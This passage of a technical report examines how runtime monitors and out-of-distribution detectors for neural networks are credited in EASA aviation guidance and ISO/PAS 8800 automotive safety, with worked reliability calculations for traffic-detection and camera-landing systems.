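Developers had hoped to use monitors to avoid most of this work. The American standards body ASTM published such a scheme, F3269-17, for unmanned aircraft. In this doer/checker architecture, a switch hands control from a complex function to a simple recovery function if a measure of safety falls too low. The complex function need not be developed rigorously if the monitor, switch and recovery function have been. EASA has not recognised the standard as an acceptable means of compliance.

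Cima and colleagues discuss an aircraft that taxis along a runway centreline using a neural network. A monitor can stop the aircraft if satellite and inertial navigation place it too far off course, if a conventional vision algorithm disagrees with the network, or if an autoencoder flags the image as unfamiliar. The designers did not trust the autoencoder or rely on it to enforce safety, so this OOD detector was a supporting measure in the terms used here.

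The report makes several objections to the scheme as a general solution:

- A simple safe reaction may not exist. A taxiing aircraft can brake, but a standstill on a runway may be dangerous, and an aircraft in flight cannot stop at all.
- The monitor may need to be as complex as the network. To notice that a traffic detector has missed an aircraft, it would have to find the aircraft itself. The developer would probably do better to put that complexity into the detector.
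- A perfect monitor only reveals failures. It does not make the network perform its task, and the network may fail often.
- The switch can create new hazards through interactions that are hard to analyse.

They conclude that the network, the tracking software and the OOD monitor should together receive a high assurance level, and that adding an ASTM-style safety monitor cannot lower that level. They leave to future work how developers could earn credit for such monitors. The safety argument therefore needs the OOD monitor, but including it does not reduce what the developer must do to assure the network.

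The objections apply most strongly to monitors that repeat the network's task, and much less to a satellite check on a taxiing aircraft, which is simple and uses different sensors. *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* (2023) finds compelling evidence that runtime assurance works well in aviation, but notes that many OOD monitors are themselves machine-learned, so the developer needs assurance that no machine-learning failure can disable the monitor. Daedalean also stood to gain if the objections were accepted, because it was developing networks under a demanding assurance process, and a competitor allowed to put a cheaper network behind a monitor could have avoided much of that cost.

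### Filtering, tracking and runs of errors

The traffic detector's network processes one image at a time. Conventional software then joins its detections into tracks, ideally one for each aircraft. A new detection starts only a tentative track, which the system reports once further detections confirm it. If the network misses the aircraft for a few images, the tracker can extrapolate its position. Tracking removes many brief errors without checking whether the input was familiar.

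Filtering assumes that the network's errors average zero, have a known spread and are uncorrelated from one image to the next. The errors need not follow a normal distribution, because the Kalman filter, a standard method for combining noisy measurements over time, is still the best linear estimator when they don't.

Unfamiliar inputs break the assumption about correlation. Sometimes a network fails on an isolated image, and changing a pixel would correct it. But in a region with little training data, a failure on one image makes a failure on the next more likely. If a network misses a given aircraft in one image out of ten and the misses are independent, it misses five images in a row once in 100,000 sequences. If each miss instead raises the chance of missing the next image to 80 per cent, this happens about once in 24 sequences.

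The guarantee described above does not rule this out, because it applies to the average error over the whole operating space. A network can meet its overall target and still be poor at finding, say, white gliders against cloud. Cima and colleagues therefore recommend measuring the error separately for subsets of that space. Where more data cannot remove a systematic error, the developer should identify the affected region and protect against the error in another way.

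### Uncertainty estimates and their limits

A monitor could also use the network's confidence, but only if that confidence is calibrated, which it often isn't in modern networks. The report mentions Platt scaling, which fits a simple model to validation data after training and uses it to adjust the probabilities. It also says developers should check calibration carefully whenever a tracker uses the confidences.

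A trained network normally gives the same output for the same image, so running it again does not measure its uncertainty. Developers can instead compare its outputs for successive video images, add noise to the input or combine several models. They can also train the network to estimate its own uncertainty. Because the network learns to do this from the same data it learns everything else from, the estimate is meaningful only for inputs from the tested distribution and cannot replace the out-of-distribution (OOD) check.

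The network's confidence also gives little indication of why it reached its answer. During development, Daedalean's detector labelled a traffic cone as a helicopter. The training images had included Robinson R66 helicopters, whose rotors sit on a roughly cone-shaped part. The report suggests methods that show which parts of an image influenced the output, so that engineers can find such mistakes before flight.

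### The traffic detector and its monitor

The system uses a 12-megapixel camera on the aircraft's nose and operates in daylight and good visibility, at least 300 feet above the ground. The report considers using it either to advise a pilot or to provide input to a fully autonomous flight control system. The system supplements an existing collision-avoidance system and can detect aircraft without transponders.

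Its proposed monitoring has three layers. The first uses simple statistical tests to compare altitude, speed, time of day and location with their expected distributions. The second uses image measures such as contrast to show whether the camera can distinguish an aircraft from the background. The system should compute these measures for parts of the image as well as the whole. In one example image, a helicopter occupies a single pixel, and an average over all 12 million pixels would reveal nothing about the conditions around it. The third layer, a more complex discriminator, would check for departures that the simpler measures miss.

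Cima and colleagues ask for a careful estimate of the probability that OOD data escape all these checks. They publish no such figure and no test results for the monitors. The public report also omits the fault tree, which would combine the failure probabilities, and the resulting assurance levels. It does include the severity of each failure, and there the benefit of a warning is visible:

| Failure | With a warning | Without a warning |
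|---|---|---|
| Pilot advisory: function lost, no collision threat | Minor | Major |
| Pilot advisory: function lost, collision threat | Minor | Hazardous |
| Autonomous: traffic alerts lost, no collision threat | Minor | Hazardous |
| Autonomous: traffic alerts lost, collision threat | Hazardous | Catastrophic |
| Autonomous: wrong traffic detection | Hazardous | Catastrophic |

This is the only credit visible in the published assessment, and it applies to the system's monitoring and warning functions as a whole. The OOD detector contributes to it only if unfamiliar inputs trigger the warning. The credit also requires the pilot to be ready to look for traffic after an alert, or an autonomous aircraft to take appropriate action. For unannounced failures, the assessment assumes that pilots stay as alert as they would be without the system, which is optimistic for a device whose purpose is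 to find traffic for them.

The published assessment does not specify the detection rate or independence needed for the credit, but an example with invented failure rates can illustrate the detection rate. Suppose unfamiliar inputs blind the autonomous system once in 10,000 flight hours, and the authority allows one hazardous failure in ten million hours, a usual figure for large aircraft. With no other aircraft nearby, such a loss is minor if the monitor reports it but hazardous otherwise, so the monitor must catch 99.9 per cent of the losses. To show that with 95 per cent confidence, the developer would need to observe 2,995 losses without a miss, which would take about 30 million flight hours.

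The monitor's independence from the network matters just as much, since both use the same camera. If low sun makes both fail in 1 per cent of the losses, and the monitor catches 99.9 per cent of the rest, unannounced failures occur about eleven times as often as allowed.

### Issue 01 of the concept paper

EASA drew on both projects for its *First usable guidance for Level 1 machine learning applications*, known as Issue 01, which it published in December 2021 after a consultation that began in April. Level 1 applications assist a human, so the guidance covers the advisory traffic detector but not the autonomous one. It is also limited to supervised learning and to models that stay fixed after approval. Its objectives state what an applicant should achieve, and many come with "anticipated means of compliance" (MOC), which are possible ways of achieving them, but neither the objectives nor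 the MOC are binding.

Several CoDANN ideas became objectives in the first concept paper. An applicant should define the ODD (CO-04), choose measures of performance and reliability (SA-01) and carry out a safety assessment that covers issues specific to machine learning (SA-02). Under DA-02, the written requirements should include data recording and monitoring of both the ODD and the performance of the AI/ML constituent, which is the part of the system that contains the model and its pre- and post-processing. An assessor can therefore expect a documented requirement for monitoring, but DA-02 sets no minimum detection rate.

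Other ideas remained suggestions. Under SA-02, the anticipated MOC include analysing and mitigating the effect of inputs outside the ODD. This is narrower than the condition in the CoDANN reports, which also covers unfamiliar inputs inside the ODD. EASA lists the distribution discriminator as one possible way for engineers to check, before flight, that the training, validation and test sets are representative. It also suggests deriving failure rates from the expected error on unseen data, but warns that these are averages and acknowledges that relating machine-learning probabilities to safety analysis is still difficult.

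Two objectives cover deliberate attacks. Applicants should identify information security risks that affect safety (IS-01) and document how they will reduce them (IS-02). The anticipated means of compliance mention poisoned data sets and inputs that look genuine to a person but cause wrong outputs. EASA leaves the defence to the applicant and does not suggest there that an out-of-distribution (OOD) monitor would provide it.

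In Issue 01, EASA expected to limit applications whose AI/ML constituents contain items at assurance level A or B, and ruled out lowering the level of any item inside such a constituent. Hazardous failures ordinarily require level B, so the limit could have applied even to the advisory traffic detector in 2021. EASA planned to revisit the limit as it gained experience. A later issue, *guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, widened the scope to include collaboration between people and machines.

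EASA did allow for a monitor outside the AI/ML constituent. In one footnote it gave the example of detecting a failed constituent and reverting to a backup without machine learning, and in another it said that the parts without AI should generally have the higher assurance level. A conventional check on altitude or image contrast could serve as this monitor, but a learned OOD detector could not easily do so, because it is itself an AI item and needs the same kind of assurance as the network it monitors.

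## EASA's monitoring objectives and proposed rules, 2024 to 2026

In March 2024 EASA published Issue 02 of its concept paper, which refined the guidance for systems that assist a person (Level 1) and extended it to systems that work alongside one (Level 2). The guidance now covers unsupervised as well as supervised learning, but still excludes models that keep learning in service. Issue 02 is not binding, but EASA may apply its contents to an individual project through a Certification Review Item, which records how the authority expects that applicant to deal with a particular issue. A developer could therefore have to meet these objectives in practice before any regulation contains them.

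One use case in Issue 02 is a camera system for landing, based on the earlier work with Daedalean. In a system of this kind, a neural network could find the runway in each image, and conventional software could then calculate the aircraft's position relative to it. If the system only displays that position, it is Level 1. If it decides at a set height whether to continue the landing or climb away, and the pilot can override it, it is Level 2. The development assurance level comes from a separate analysis, because the AI level does not determine how critical the system is, and even a display can be safety-critical if pilots depend on it.

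### Inputs outside the tested conditions

Under objective SA-01, the applicant carries out a safety assessment covering the problems specific to machine learning. Conventional practice assigns failure probabilities to hardware but not to software, on the view that a rigorous development process makes software errors rare enough. A neural network makes some errors even when its developers have followed that process fully, so the assessment may also need an estimate of how often the network fails. EASA wants the resulting risk to be no higher than that of an equivalent traditional system.

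One of the anticipated means of compliance, MOC SA-01-3, deals with inputs outside the ODD of the AI/ML constituent or outside the operational domain of the whole system. EASA expects applicants to need one or more of the following:

- monitoring that detects such inputs
- functions that let the constituent keep doing its job outside its ODD
- functions that keep the whole system safe outside its operational domain

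Detecting a bad input is not enough; the system also needs to respond, and the right response depends on which boundary the aircraft has crossed. Suppose the landing system should work in visibility down to five kilometres, but the network's ODD stops at eight. At six kilometres the aircraft is still in the operational domain, so the constituent should still deliver a position, perhaps with help from satellite navigation. At three kilometres the system cannot perform its function. EASA then expects monitoring combined with alerts and procedures, which here would probably mean climbing away from the runway.

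EASA considers these boundaries fairly easy to monitor for simple data such as tables, and much harder for images and language. For images, where a monitor matters most, it says only that techniques such as the out-of-distribution discriminator from the first CoDANN report "could be envisaged".

Issue 02 separates monitoring of the ODD from detection of out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs, and under DA-02 the written requirements for the constituent should include both. An input can be inside the ODD and still be unfamiliar, like the pedestrian in carnival costume, and an untested combination of ordinary conditions is enough to cause this. If the training images show low sun only over wide runways and narrow runways only at noon, a monitor that checks sun angle and runway width separately will accept low sun over a narrow runway.

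Applicants also list the sources of uncertainty and classify each as epistemic or aleatory. They address epistemic uncertainty mostly before flight, through learning assurance, by collecting better data or refining the ODD. They reduce aleatory uncertainty, such as sensor noise, as far as practical and assess what remains at the system level. An in-flight OOD detector targets epistemic uncertainty, so in this scheme it catches what learning assurance missed. EASA adds that a network's uncertainty estimates may feed monitoring functions that "contribute to the safety case", but does not specify how much those functions contribute.

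### Monitoring inputs, outputs and confidence

The more detailed monitoring objectives appear under explainability, because the results can form part of the information that users and investigators receive. They work as follows for the imagined landing system:

| Objective | What the applicant provides | Example |
|---|---|---|
| EXP-04 | An indication of confidence in the output | An estimated position error of 8 metres |
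| EXP-05 | A check that inputs stay within the ODD, in range and distribution | Limits on distance and brightness, plus a comparison with the development images |
| EXP-06 | A check that outputs stay within performance limits | An alarm if the calculated position jumps by 50 metres |
| EXP-07 | A check that confidence stays within its specified level | An alarm if the estimated error exceeds 15 metres |
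| EXP-08 | A record of the results of the three checks | Alarms and measured values, stored with the time |

EXP-05 describes a runtime input monitor almost exactly. The words "range and distribution" cover the case in which each image is acceptable but the images from a whole flight do not match the tested mixture. How strictly the objective applies depends on the assurance level and the AI level. EASA's proportionality tables separate objectives that the applicant should satisfy with independence, those the applicant should satisfy without that requirement, and those left to the applicant's discretion.

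EXP-06 is harder to meet than it appears in the table. To check whether the calculated position is accurate, the system would need the true position, and if it had a reliable source for that, it might not need the camera. In practice, the developer has to compare the output with that of another sensor or test whether it is physically plausible. An error that grows slowly and smoothly could pass a plausibility test.

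The three checks overlap by an unknown amount. Suppose that, of 100 wrong positions, the input check catches 60, the output check 50 and the confidence check 40. If the checks work independently, 12 errors get past all three. If the output and confidence checks catch only errors that the input check also catches, 40 get past. An applicant who wants to claim the lower figure has to test the checks together on the same errors.

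### What happens after the alarm

Under EXP-18, training and instructions should explain how to handle the results of ODD and confidence monitoring. Under EXP-19, users should learn of unsafe operating conditions in time to correct them. At a descent rate of 700 feet a minute, an aircraft 200 feet above the runway is about 17 seconds from touching down. A monitor that takes five seconds to confirm an alarm uses nearly a third of that time.

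The pilot's reaction can therefore be part of the safety argument, whereas UL 4600 gives no credit for a human who takes over. But EASA does not accept systems that create over-reliance, and it expects tests to confirm that users can still oversee the system. It also recognises that users may lose trust in an unreliable system and switch it off. A monitor with too many false alarms could easily have that effect.

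The recording objectives partly solve a problem that came up with UL 4600, where a monitor's own log doesn't show what the monitor missed. Under the means of compliance for EXP-09, recording starts no later than the AI-based system and continues for as long as the system operates. The record should allow analysts to reconstruct the inputs and outputs around any deviation from expected behaviour. If a wrong runway position raised no alarm, engineers can go back to the images, but only after someone, such as the airline, discovers the error.

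EASA wants these data for the operator's day-to-day safety management, the applicant's continuing assessment of the design, and accident investigation, which is the only one of these uses that needs a crash-protected recorder.

### Extra protection where assurance is incomplete

EASA accepts that developers may be unable to open the "AI black box" far enough to meet every objective on learning assurance and explainability. Under SRM-01, the applicant decides whether the remaining risk requires an additional layer of protection, which EASA calls safety risk mitigation. The need grows with the AI level and with how critical the constituent is, and it also depends on relevant in-service experience. Under SRM-02, the applicant then puts that protection in place.

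EASA's main example is a monitor on the constituent's output, combined with a traditional backup. When the monitor detects a problem, the system disables the AI function and the backup takes over. Another option lets users switch off the AI function so that wrong outputs do not distract them. Neither example is an input monitor. This makes some sense, because an output monitor can catch a wrong position whatever caused it, and the backup supplies a replacement. An OOD detector can flag an unusual image but cannot supply a replacement position.

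Applicants may use mitigation to make up for gaps in learning assurance or explainability, but not for gaps in the safety assessment, information security or ethics. Input monitoring comes under both explainability and the safety assessment. An applicant who cannot fully monitor the distribution of images under EXP-05 could propose an independent output check and a conventional backup to cover the shortfall. The applicant could not use the same backup as a reason to skip the analysis of inputs outside the ODD, which is part of SA-01.

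The safety assessment also covers the additional layer. Where necessary, the applicant sets safety requirements for the layer, verifies them, and shows that the layer is independent enough of the AI/ML constituent. A layer with such requirements is a safety mechanism in the sense used here. The input monitor of EXP-05 is one only if the applicant also bases a safety claim on it.

### Monitors inside and outside the constituent

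In aviation, credit for a monitor could justify less rigorous development of the network or reduce the calculated probability of a dangerous failure.

Issue 02 largely rules out the first route for monitors inside the constituent. It keeps both limits from Issue 01, the exclusion of level A and B items and the ban on lowering any item's level, and sets corresponding limits for air traffic systems. If the landing constituent is at level C and contains both the runway network and a learned OOD detector, the detector cannot justify developing the network to level D. EASA's explanation for the limits is that there is little operational experience with the guidance and that some difficult objectives at the highest levels still lack a means of compliance.

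The ban on reductions applies to items inside constituents, so it does not appear to rule out a lower level for a constituent whose monitor is outside it. Issue 02 refers applicants to the aviation standard ED-79B/ARP4754B for assigning levels. Under that standard, if two independent parts must both fail to cause a hazardous event, one can carry level B and the other a lower level. A conventional position check with its own backup could take level B, which might leave the camera constituent at level C, within EASA's limit. EASA would still have to accept that the check and the camera constituent are independent.

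Cima and colleagues were stricter about added safety monitors, though their objections apply less to a simple position check of this kind.

The second kind of credit comes from the numbers. EASA describes a procedure in which the applicant lists the constituent's failure modes, measures the model's error, adds a margin for unseen data, and then analyses how post-processing changes the probability of failure. EASA does not mention input monitors at that last step, but a monitor that withholds bad outputs would fit there:

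unannounced error rate = (measured error rate + margin) × share of errors the monitor misses

Suppose the network gives a dangerously wrong position in 0.6 of every 1,000 test approaches and the margin is 0.4. The applicant then assumes one error per 1,000 approaches. If the monitor missed 10 of 100 errors in testing, the measured miss rate gives one unannounced error per 10,000 approaches. But EASA wants conservative estimates, and 10 misses in 100 are compatible with a true miss rate as high as about 16 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence, so 1.6 per 10,000 is more defensible.

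Like the CoDANN guarantee, these figures hold only for inputs from the tested distribution. The applicant can therefore best justify the credit for familiar inputs on which the network fails, rather than for the unfamiliar inputs an OOD detector is meant to catch.

| | Monitor inside the AI/ML constituent | Monitor outside it |
|---|---|---|
| Example | Learned OOD detector that reads the network's internal values | Conventional comparison with satellite position |
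| Effect on the network's assurance level | None | Possibly a lower level, if the parts are independent |
| Effect on calculated failure probability | Possible for tested kinds of error | Possible, and a backup can add to it |
| Main weakness | Shares the network's camera and often its training data | May not detect that an image is unfamiliar |

### Tests before approval

Applicants verify the trained model in adverse conditions under LM-13, and do the same under IMP-10 for the inference model, the version that runs on the aircraft. The test cases should include OOD and adversarial inputs. Both objectives concern the robustness of the model, so passing them does not show that a monitor works. Applicants verify the monitor under DA-10, which covers each requirement allocated to the constituent, including OOD detection. It would be sensible to use the same test images for the model and the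 monitor.

Repeating the tests on the aircraft version matters for a monitor that reads the network's internal values. Developers often compress a network so that it runs fast enough on board, and this can shift those values slightly. The network may still find every runway, but the monitor may raise twice as many alarms if it uses a threshold chosen on the development computer.

The applicant also has to show that the data cover the ODD. *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (2026) identifies DM-08 and LM-16 as the relevant objectives. EASA suggests dividing the space of operating parameters into hypercubes, boxes that each cover a narrow range of every parameter, and checking how densely the data fill them. The number of boxes grows exponentially with the number of parameters. Eight parameters with ten ranges each make 100 million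 boxes, and a million images could put data in at most 1 per cent of them.

Some of those boxes describe impossible conditions, such as a high sun at midnight. EASA allows for dependencies between parameters when the applicant defines the operational domain, but removing impossible combinations probably doesn't help enough. A monitor that raised an alarm in every empty box would be useless unless real flights stayed almost entirely in boxes that contain data.

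Developers also have to choose the ODD's parameters, and according to *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026), EASA gives only limited guidance on turning assumptions about the whole system into an ODD for the constituent. If the developers of the landing system never thought of reflections on a wet runway, the ODD has no limit for reflections, and a monitor that checks the listed parameters will not check for them.

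Independence needs evidence of its own. EASA asks applicants who duplicate a function to check that the errors of the two items are uncorrelated. The check matters because a small correlation can undo most of the benefit. If the network fails with probability p and the monitor with probability q, the chance that both fail on the same approach is:

P(both fail) = pq + ρ√[p(1 − p)q(1 − q)]

Here ρ is the correlation between the two failures. If each failure occurs once in 1,000 approaches and ρ is zero, both occur together once in a million. If ρ is 0.1, they occur together about once in 10,000, a hundred times as often. Low sun in a shared camera could easily produce that much correlation. The applicant would need about three million approaches without a joint failure to demonstrate the one-in-a-million figure directly with 95 per cent confidence.

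### Thresholds in service

Under SA-02, the applicant identifies the data needed to check the design's assumptions in service. SA-03 adds metrics, target values, thresholds and evaluation periods. These thresholds are meant to reveal slow changes across many flights, unlike the alarm threshold in the cockpit.

Suppose 5 per cent of the development approaches had snow on the ground, and the applicant wants to notice if the share in service rises to 20 per cent. The applicant could investigate when more than 10 of the last 100 approaches had snow. If the share is still 5 per cent, this rule raises a false alarm about 1 per cent of the time. If the share has risen to 20 per cent, the rule misses the change about 0.6 per cent of the time. An airline that cannot wait for 100 approaches could investigate when more than 2 of the last 20 had snow, but false alarms would then rise to 8 per cent and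 missed changes to 21 per cent.

These figures treat the approaches as independent, but flights in the same week of winter are not, so a real evaluation period would have to be longer or cover more airports. Evaluators can also count only the conditions they have already defined a metric for. They could easily record snow, for example, but might miss a new kind of runway lighting.

### No set detection rate

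None of these objectives sets a detection rate or a false-alarm limit for the monitor. The applicant writes the requirement and the authority decides whether it is adequate. UL 4600 works in much the same way, but it lacks the link that the aviation authority sets between the severity of a failure and its acceptable probability. An aviation applicant can work backwards from that probability to the required detection rate, as in the example of the traffic detector that had to report 99.9 per cent of its failures.

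An acceptable false alarm rate is harder to derive from a safety target. The traffic detector's assessment classed a loss of the advisory function as minor if the pilot received a warning. A false alarm on such a system is a needless loss of function with a warning, so the safety assessment alone might allow many of them. Pilot acceptance is the stronger constraint, since pilots may stop using a system that repeatedly warns them not to rely on it. For the landing system, unnecessary climbs away from the runway also carry some risk, and the applicant should count them.

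### NPA 2025-07

Article 108 of the EU's AI Act, which came into force in August 2024, amended the EU's basic law on aviation safety. On 10 November 2025, EASA issued Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, presenting it as a response to the Act's requirements for high-risk AI systems. The proposal covers Level 1 and Level 2 systems and would apply first in the aviation domains that Article 108 identifies, and perhaps later in others. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* calls it the first comprehensive attempt at a regulatory framework for AI across all aviation sectors, and says its requirements are not tied to any particular technology.

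EASA's NPA 2025-07 proposes detailed specifications together with acceptable means of compliance and guidance material (Czech Civil Aviation Authority, *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07*, 2025). A detailed specification defines what the applicant should achieve. An acceptable means of compliance is one recognised way of achieving it, and an applicant may propose another. Guidance material is explanatory. If the specification includes input monitoring, the landing system needs some way to do it. If an OOD discriminator appears only in the means of compliance, the developer can propose a different technique and argue that it is just as good.

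The objective numbers in Issue 02 are an unreliable guide to these layers. Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* shows how EASA was rearranging its ethics objectives to fit the articles of the AI Act. Over-reliance, for instance, moves to human factors, while the objective on environmental impact stays as it was. In Issue 02, EASA expected the first rulemaking step to produce a general "Part-AI" with supporting material, but the notice contains detailed specifications.

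EASA (2026) outlined its framework in a September paper for Asian and Pacific aviation authorities. The paper lists performance monitoring under AI assurance, along with robustness testing and a clear link to the safety assessment, and treats explainability as a separate theme. It encourages authorities to ask how applicants will detect degraded performance and data drift after deployment. It does not mention a specific kind of input monitor or a detection rate.

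According to the same paper, an AI tool may need no qualification if someone independently verifies all its outputs. If an organisation relies on the outputs without such a check, it should qualify the tool to a level that matches the risk. This principle resembles the distinction between safety mechanisms and supporting measures. It could affect monitors indirectly, because developers may use AI tools to label test images for an OOD detector.

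### Level 3 and proposed Issue 03

On 3 June 2026 EASA published a proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper, which it says completes the technical scope planned in its AI roadmap (EASA, 2026). The proposal adds reinforcement learning and symbolic AI and extends the guidance to Level 3, "advanced automation", where the human user may be remote or absent.

At Level 2, the pilot can intervene in the system's actions whether or not an alarm sounds. Issue 02 defines the user at Level 3A as having only limited authority, "upon alerting". If a monitor catches 90 of 100 wrong outputs and an attentive Level 2 pilot notices 7 of the other 10, 3 remain. With a remote supervisor who waits for alerts, all 10 remain. To match the Level 2 result, the monitor would have to miss only 3 per cent of errors instead of 10. A monitor that was a useful addition at Level 2 can therefore become a safety mechanism at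 Level 3A, even if its software doesn't change.

False alarms also become a greater burden when one operator supervises several aircraft. Issue 02 gives the example of an operator who supervises a fleet of unmanned aircraft and terminates the operation of one of them after an alert. If the fleet has 20 aircraft and each raises a false alarm every two hours, the operator must handle ten an hour, which takes half their time at three minutes each. If each aircraft raises one every half hour, the operator needs two hours to handle each hour's false alarms.

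Level 3B has no human supervisor to alert. According to mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog summary of the proposed paper's opening chapters, EASA distinguishes two kinds of oversight for Level 3. In remote oversight, a person steps in when the system raises an alert. In delegated oversight, an independent "operational oversight system" replaces the human supervisor. An input monitor could be the part of such a system that warns of unusual images, but the system would also have to choose a safe action and carry it out, and Cima and colleagues had already pointed out that an aircraft in flight cannot simply stop.

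According to the blog, the role of safety risk mitigation also changes. Issue 02 uses it to fill gaps in learning assurance and explainability, while the proposed Issue 03 uses it to address the dangers of advanced automation with little or no direct human oversight. That would make runtime protection more central to the safety argument for Level 3 systems.

The proposed paper would also add a new way to lower an assurance level. According to mefby, an AI system that demonstrably makes operations safer overall could have its level reduced by one. This would not apply to the most catastrophic failures or below a defined floor, and an EASA board would judge each case. The credit would be for the net benefit of the whole system, so adding a monitor would not be enough to claim it, though a good monitor might contribute to that benefit. The paper also provides for "shadow operations", in which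 a system runs to gather real-world data. Developers could use these to measure how often a monitor raises false alarms before anyone has to act on its alarms.

The new techniques create further difficulties for input monitoring. A reinforcement learning system learns by trial and error, and its own actions partly determine the situations it meets. A small change in its behaviour can therefore lead it into conditions it rarely visited in training, even at the same airport in the same weather. Symbolic AI reasons from stored knowledge, so an unfamiliar input is one that its knowledge base does not cover, and comparing the input with training images would not reveal this.

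### The rulemaking timetable

Neither of the two texts is final. The NPA was open for comment for three months from November 2025, according to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open*, and EASA planned a second notice in 2026 to apply the general framework in the rules for each aviation domain. The regulations that EASA lists as affected cover air taxis, aircrew, air traffic control and aerodromes, among others. In the September 2026 paper, EASA listed NPA 2025-07 among its recent work but did not list a second notice.

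Comments on the concept paper closed on 12 August 2026, and EASA's *More information on the concept paper consultation* still labels it "Proposed Issue 3". Issue 02 therefore remains the latest finished guidance. Waller shows the consolidation phase, which includes the rulemaking and Issue 03, running until 2027. A company seeking to certify the landing system in December 2026 would still apply under the existing certification specifications, and EASA would settle what the monitor has to do through special conditions and Certification Review Items based on its guidance.

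## ISO/PAS 8800, December 2024: monitors among the measures for automotive AI

ISO published *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* in December 2024, nine months after EASA's Issue 02. Under this specification, a runtime monitor becomes a safety mechanism when the developer allocates safety requirements to it, even if it is a learned model. The integrity level and any required detection rate have to come from the analysis of the whole vehicle, which the specification leaves to other standards.

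ISO sells the 172-page text for 227 Swiss francs and publishes only the introduction and contents list for free. People who haven't bought it can therefore read ISO's own words on scope and purpose, but must rely on secondary sources for most of what the standard requires. *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025) restates many of the requirements in a worked example for BSI, the British standards body. Hawkins teaches at the University of York and belongs to the British committee that mirrors ISO's.

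### What the specification adds

ISO says that ISO/PAS 8800 tailors or extends two existing standards to cover AI: ISO 26262, on malfunctions, and ISO 21448, on performance limits. Its scope is wider than that of ISO 21448, which applies where safety depends on understanding the vehicle's surroundings. For example, ISO/PAS 8800 covers an engine controller that uses AI to improve its performance, but ISO 21448 does not.

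ISO proposes a causal model for performance limits, which developers use to derive safety requirements and measures to reduce risk. Scholz, Schäfer and colleagues (2025) describe the chain of causes in *Ensuring Trustworthiness of AI-Enhanced Embedded Systems*, a white paper from the chipmaker Infineon and the research institute Fraunhofer IKS. A weakness in development, such as incomplete training data, reduces a safety-related property such as robustness, and the model then produces wrong outputs. Better data would address an early cause in this chain, while a monitor can only act once an unfamiliar input has reached the car.

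ISO states in the introduction that it cannot set detailed requirements for achieving acceptable risk, because uses of AI vary too much and the technology changes too fast. The document focuses instead on how to build an assurance argument for each project, an approach close to that of UL 4600. Its contents list has headings for categories of evidence, the role of quantitative targets and evaluating the argument.

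An informative annex gives an example argument. In ISO's August 2024 draft, this annex includes "assurance claim points", where the developer adds support for an assumption, an inference or a piece of evidence. An argument that relies on a fog monitor might need support for the assumption that the test fog resembles real fog, the inference that an alarm leads to a safe stop, and the test evidence, which depends on the images having been labelled correctly.

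### Monitors in the AI safety lifecycle

The headings in ISO's published contents list and the August draft show where monitoring comes in:

| Stage | Headings relevant to monitors | Location |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements | Managing uncertainty; metrics, measurements and threshold design | Clause 9 |
| Design | Architectural redundancy | Annex G |
| Design | Out-of-distribution data and distributional shift, with their mitigation | Annex G |
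| Design | Confidence calibration and uncertainty quantification | Annex G, among training measures |
| Design | Dynamic environment monitoring | Annex G |
| Operation | Technical safety measures; field data collection | Clause 14 |

Out-of-distribution (OOD) data and uncertainty quantification appear by name only in the headings of Annex G, which is informative. The headings on data, verification and safety analysis do not mention monitors, and no heading mentions diagnostic coverage or cybersecurity.

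According to the requirements that Hawkins restates, the developer has to define the input space at the start of the lifecycle, meaning the range of inputs the AI system should handle. If the system meets its requirements in only part of that space, the developer has to report this to the engineers responsible for the whole vehicle. They could then exclude dense fog from the ODD, for example, and add a monitor that recognises it. The developer also has to identify requirements that support safety measures during operation.

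At the design stage, the developer defines measures that make the AI components meet their requirements, and further measures that reduce the risk from the errors that remain. A monitor is one of these further measures. The developer must argue that the chosen combination of measures is effective, so they could include an OOD detector without claiming a separate figure for its effectiveness.

Data requirements must trace back to the AI safety requirements, so a learned OOD detector needs suitable data of its own, probably including out-of-distribution images that the pedestrian detector never sees in training. During verification, every test case for an AI component needs pass/fail criteria, so the developer has to choose a limit for the monitor, although ISO does not supply one. Scholz and colleagues also place OOD detection at this stage, alongside robustness tests.

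Safety analysis then looks for errors that could violate the requirements, and for their causes. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) lists fault trees and several other established methods as suitable. A fault tree could show whether one foggy lens would disable both the detector and its monitor.

Ansys, which sells engineering simulation software, summarises the aim during operation as repeatedly re-evaluating the assurance argument and detecting data drift early. Abbaspour and colleagues report that any modified AI system needs approval again before it returns to service. Retraining a learned monitor would presumably count as a modification, even if the pedestrian detector stayed the same.

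### Allocation, integrity levels and learned monitors

ISO states that the guidance applies wherever developers can foreseeably allocate safety requirements to AI, whether the AI performs the function or acts as a safety mechanism. An OOD detector with a required detection rate is therefore a safety mechanism, while one that only logs images is a supporting measure. A monitor without AI can also be a safety mechanism, but its developer would use ISO 26262 directly.

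Neither ISO's introduction nor the requirements that Hawkins restates give an integrity level or a coverage figure for a monitor. Hazard and risk analysis are outside the scope of ISO/PAS 8800, so any integrity level for a monitor comes from the vehicle-level analysis under ISO 26262. The requirements of ISO 26262 also apply to random hardware faults and conventional systematic faults. The computer that runs an OOD detector can therefore have a hardware coverage target, but there is no coverage target for how well the detector recognises unfamiliar images.

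A learned monitor also has to go through the AI safety lifecycle, with its own requirements, data, tests and safety analysis. This is a lot of work for a component that the developer may have added because the first network was hard to assure.

Abbaspour and colleagues at Qualcomm apply part of this process to a learned monitor. Their example is a car that lets the driver take both hands off the wheel on motorways. A perception module determines whether the car is inside the ODD. If the module misidentifies a parallel road as the motorway, the car may offer hands-off driving where the function does not work.

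Their ISO 26262 analysis gives this error no integrity level, only the rating "quality management", because the driver remains responsible for the car. Under ISO 21448 the same error is a hazard that needs further assessment. The module therefore has no integrity level but still receives safety requirements, including these:

- It classifies the car's location as inside or outside the ODD with at least 99 per cent accuracy, and makes no more than one false classification in ten hours.
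- It calculates its confidence at least five times a second. If the value falls below 0.80, the car requests a safe state within 100 milliseconds.
- Its accuracy falls by less than 1 per cent when the satellite position is off by five metres.

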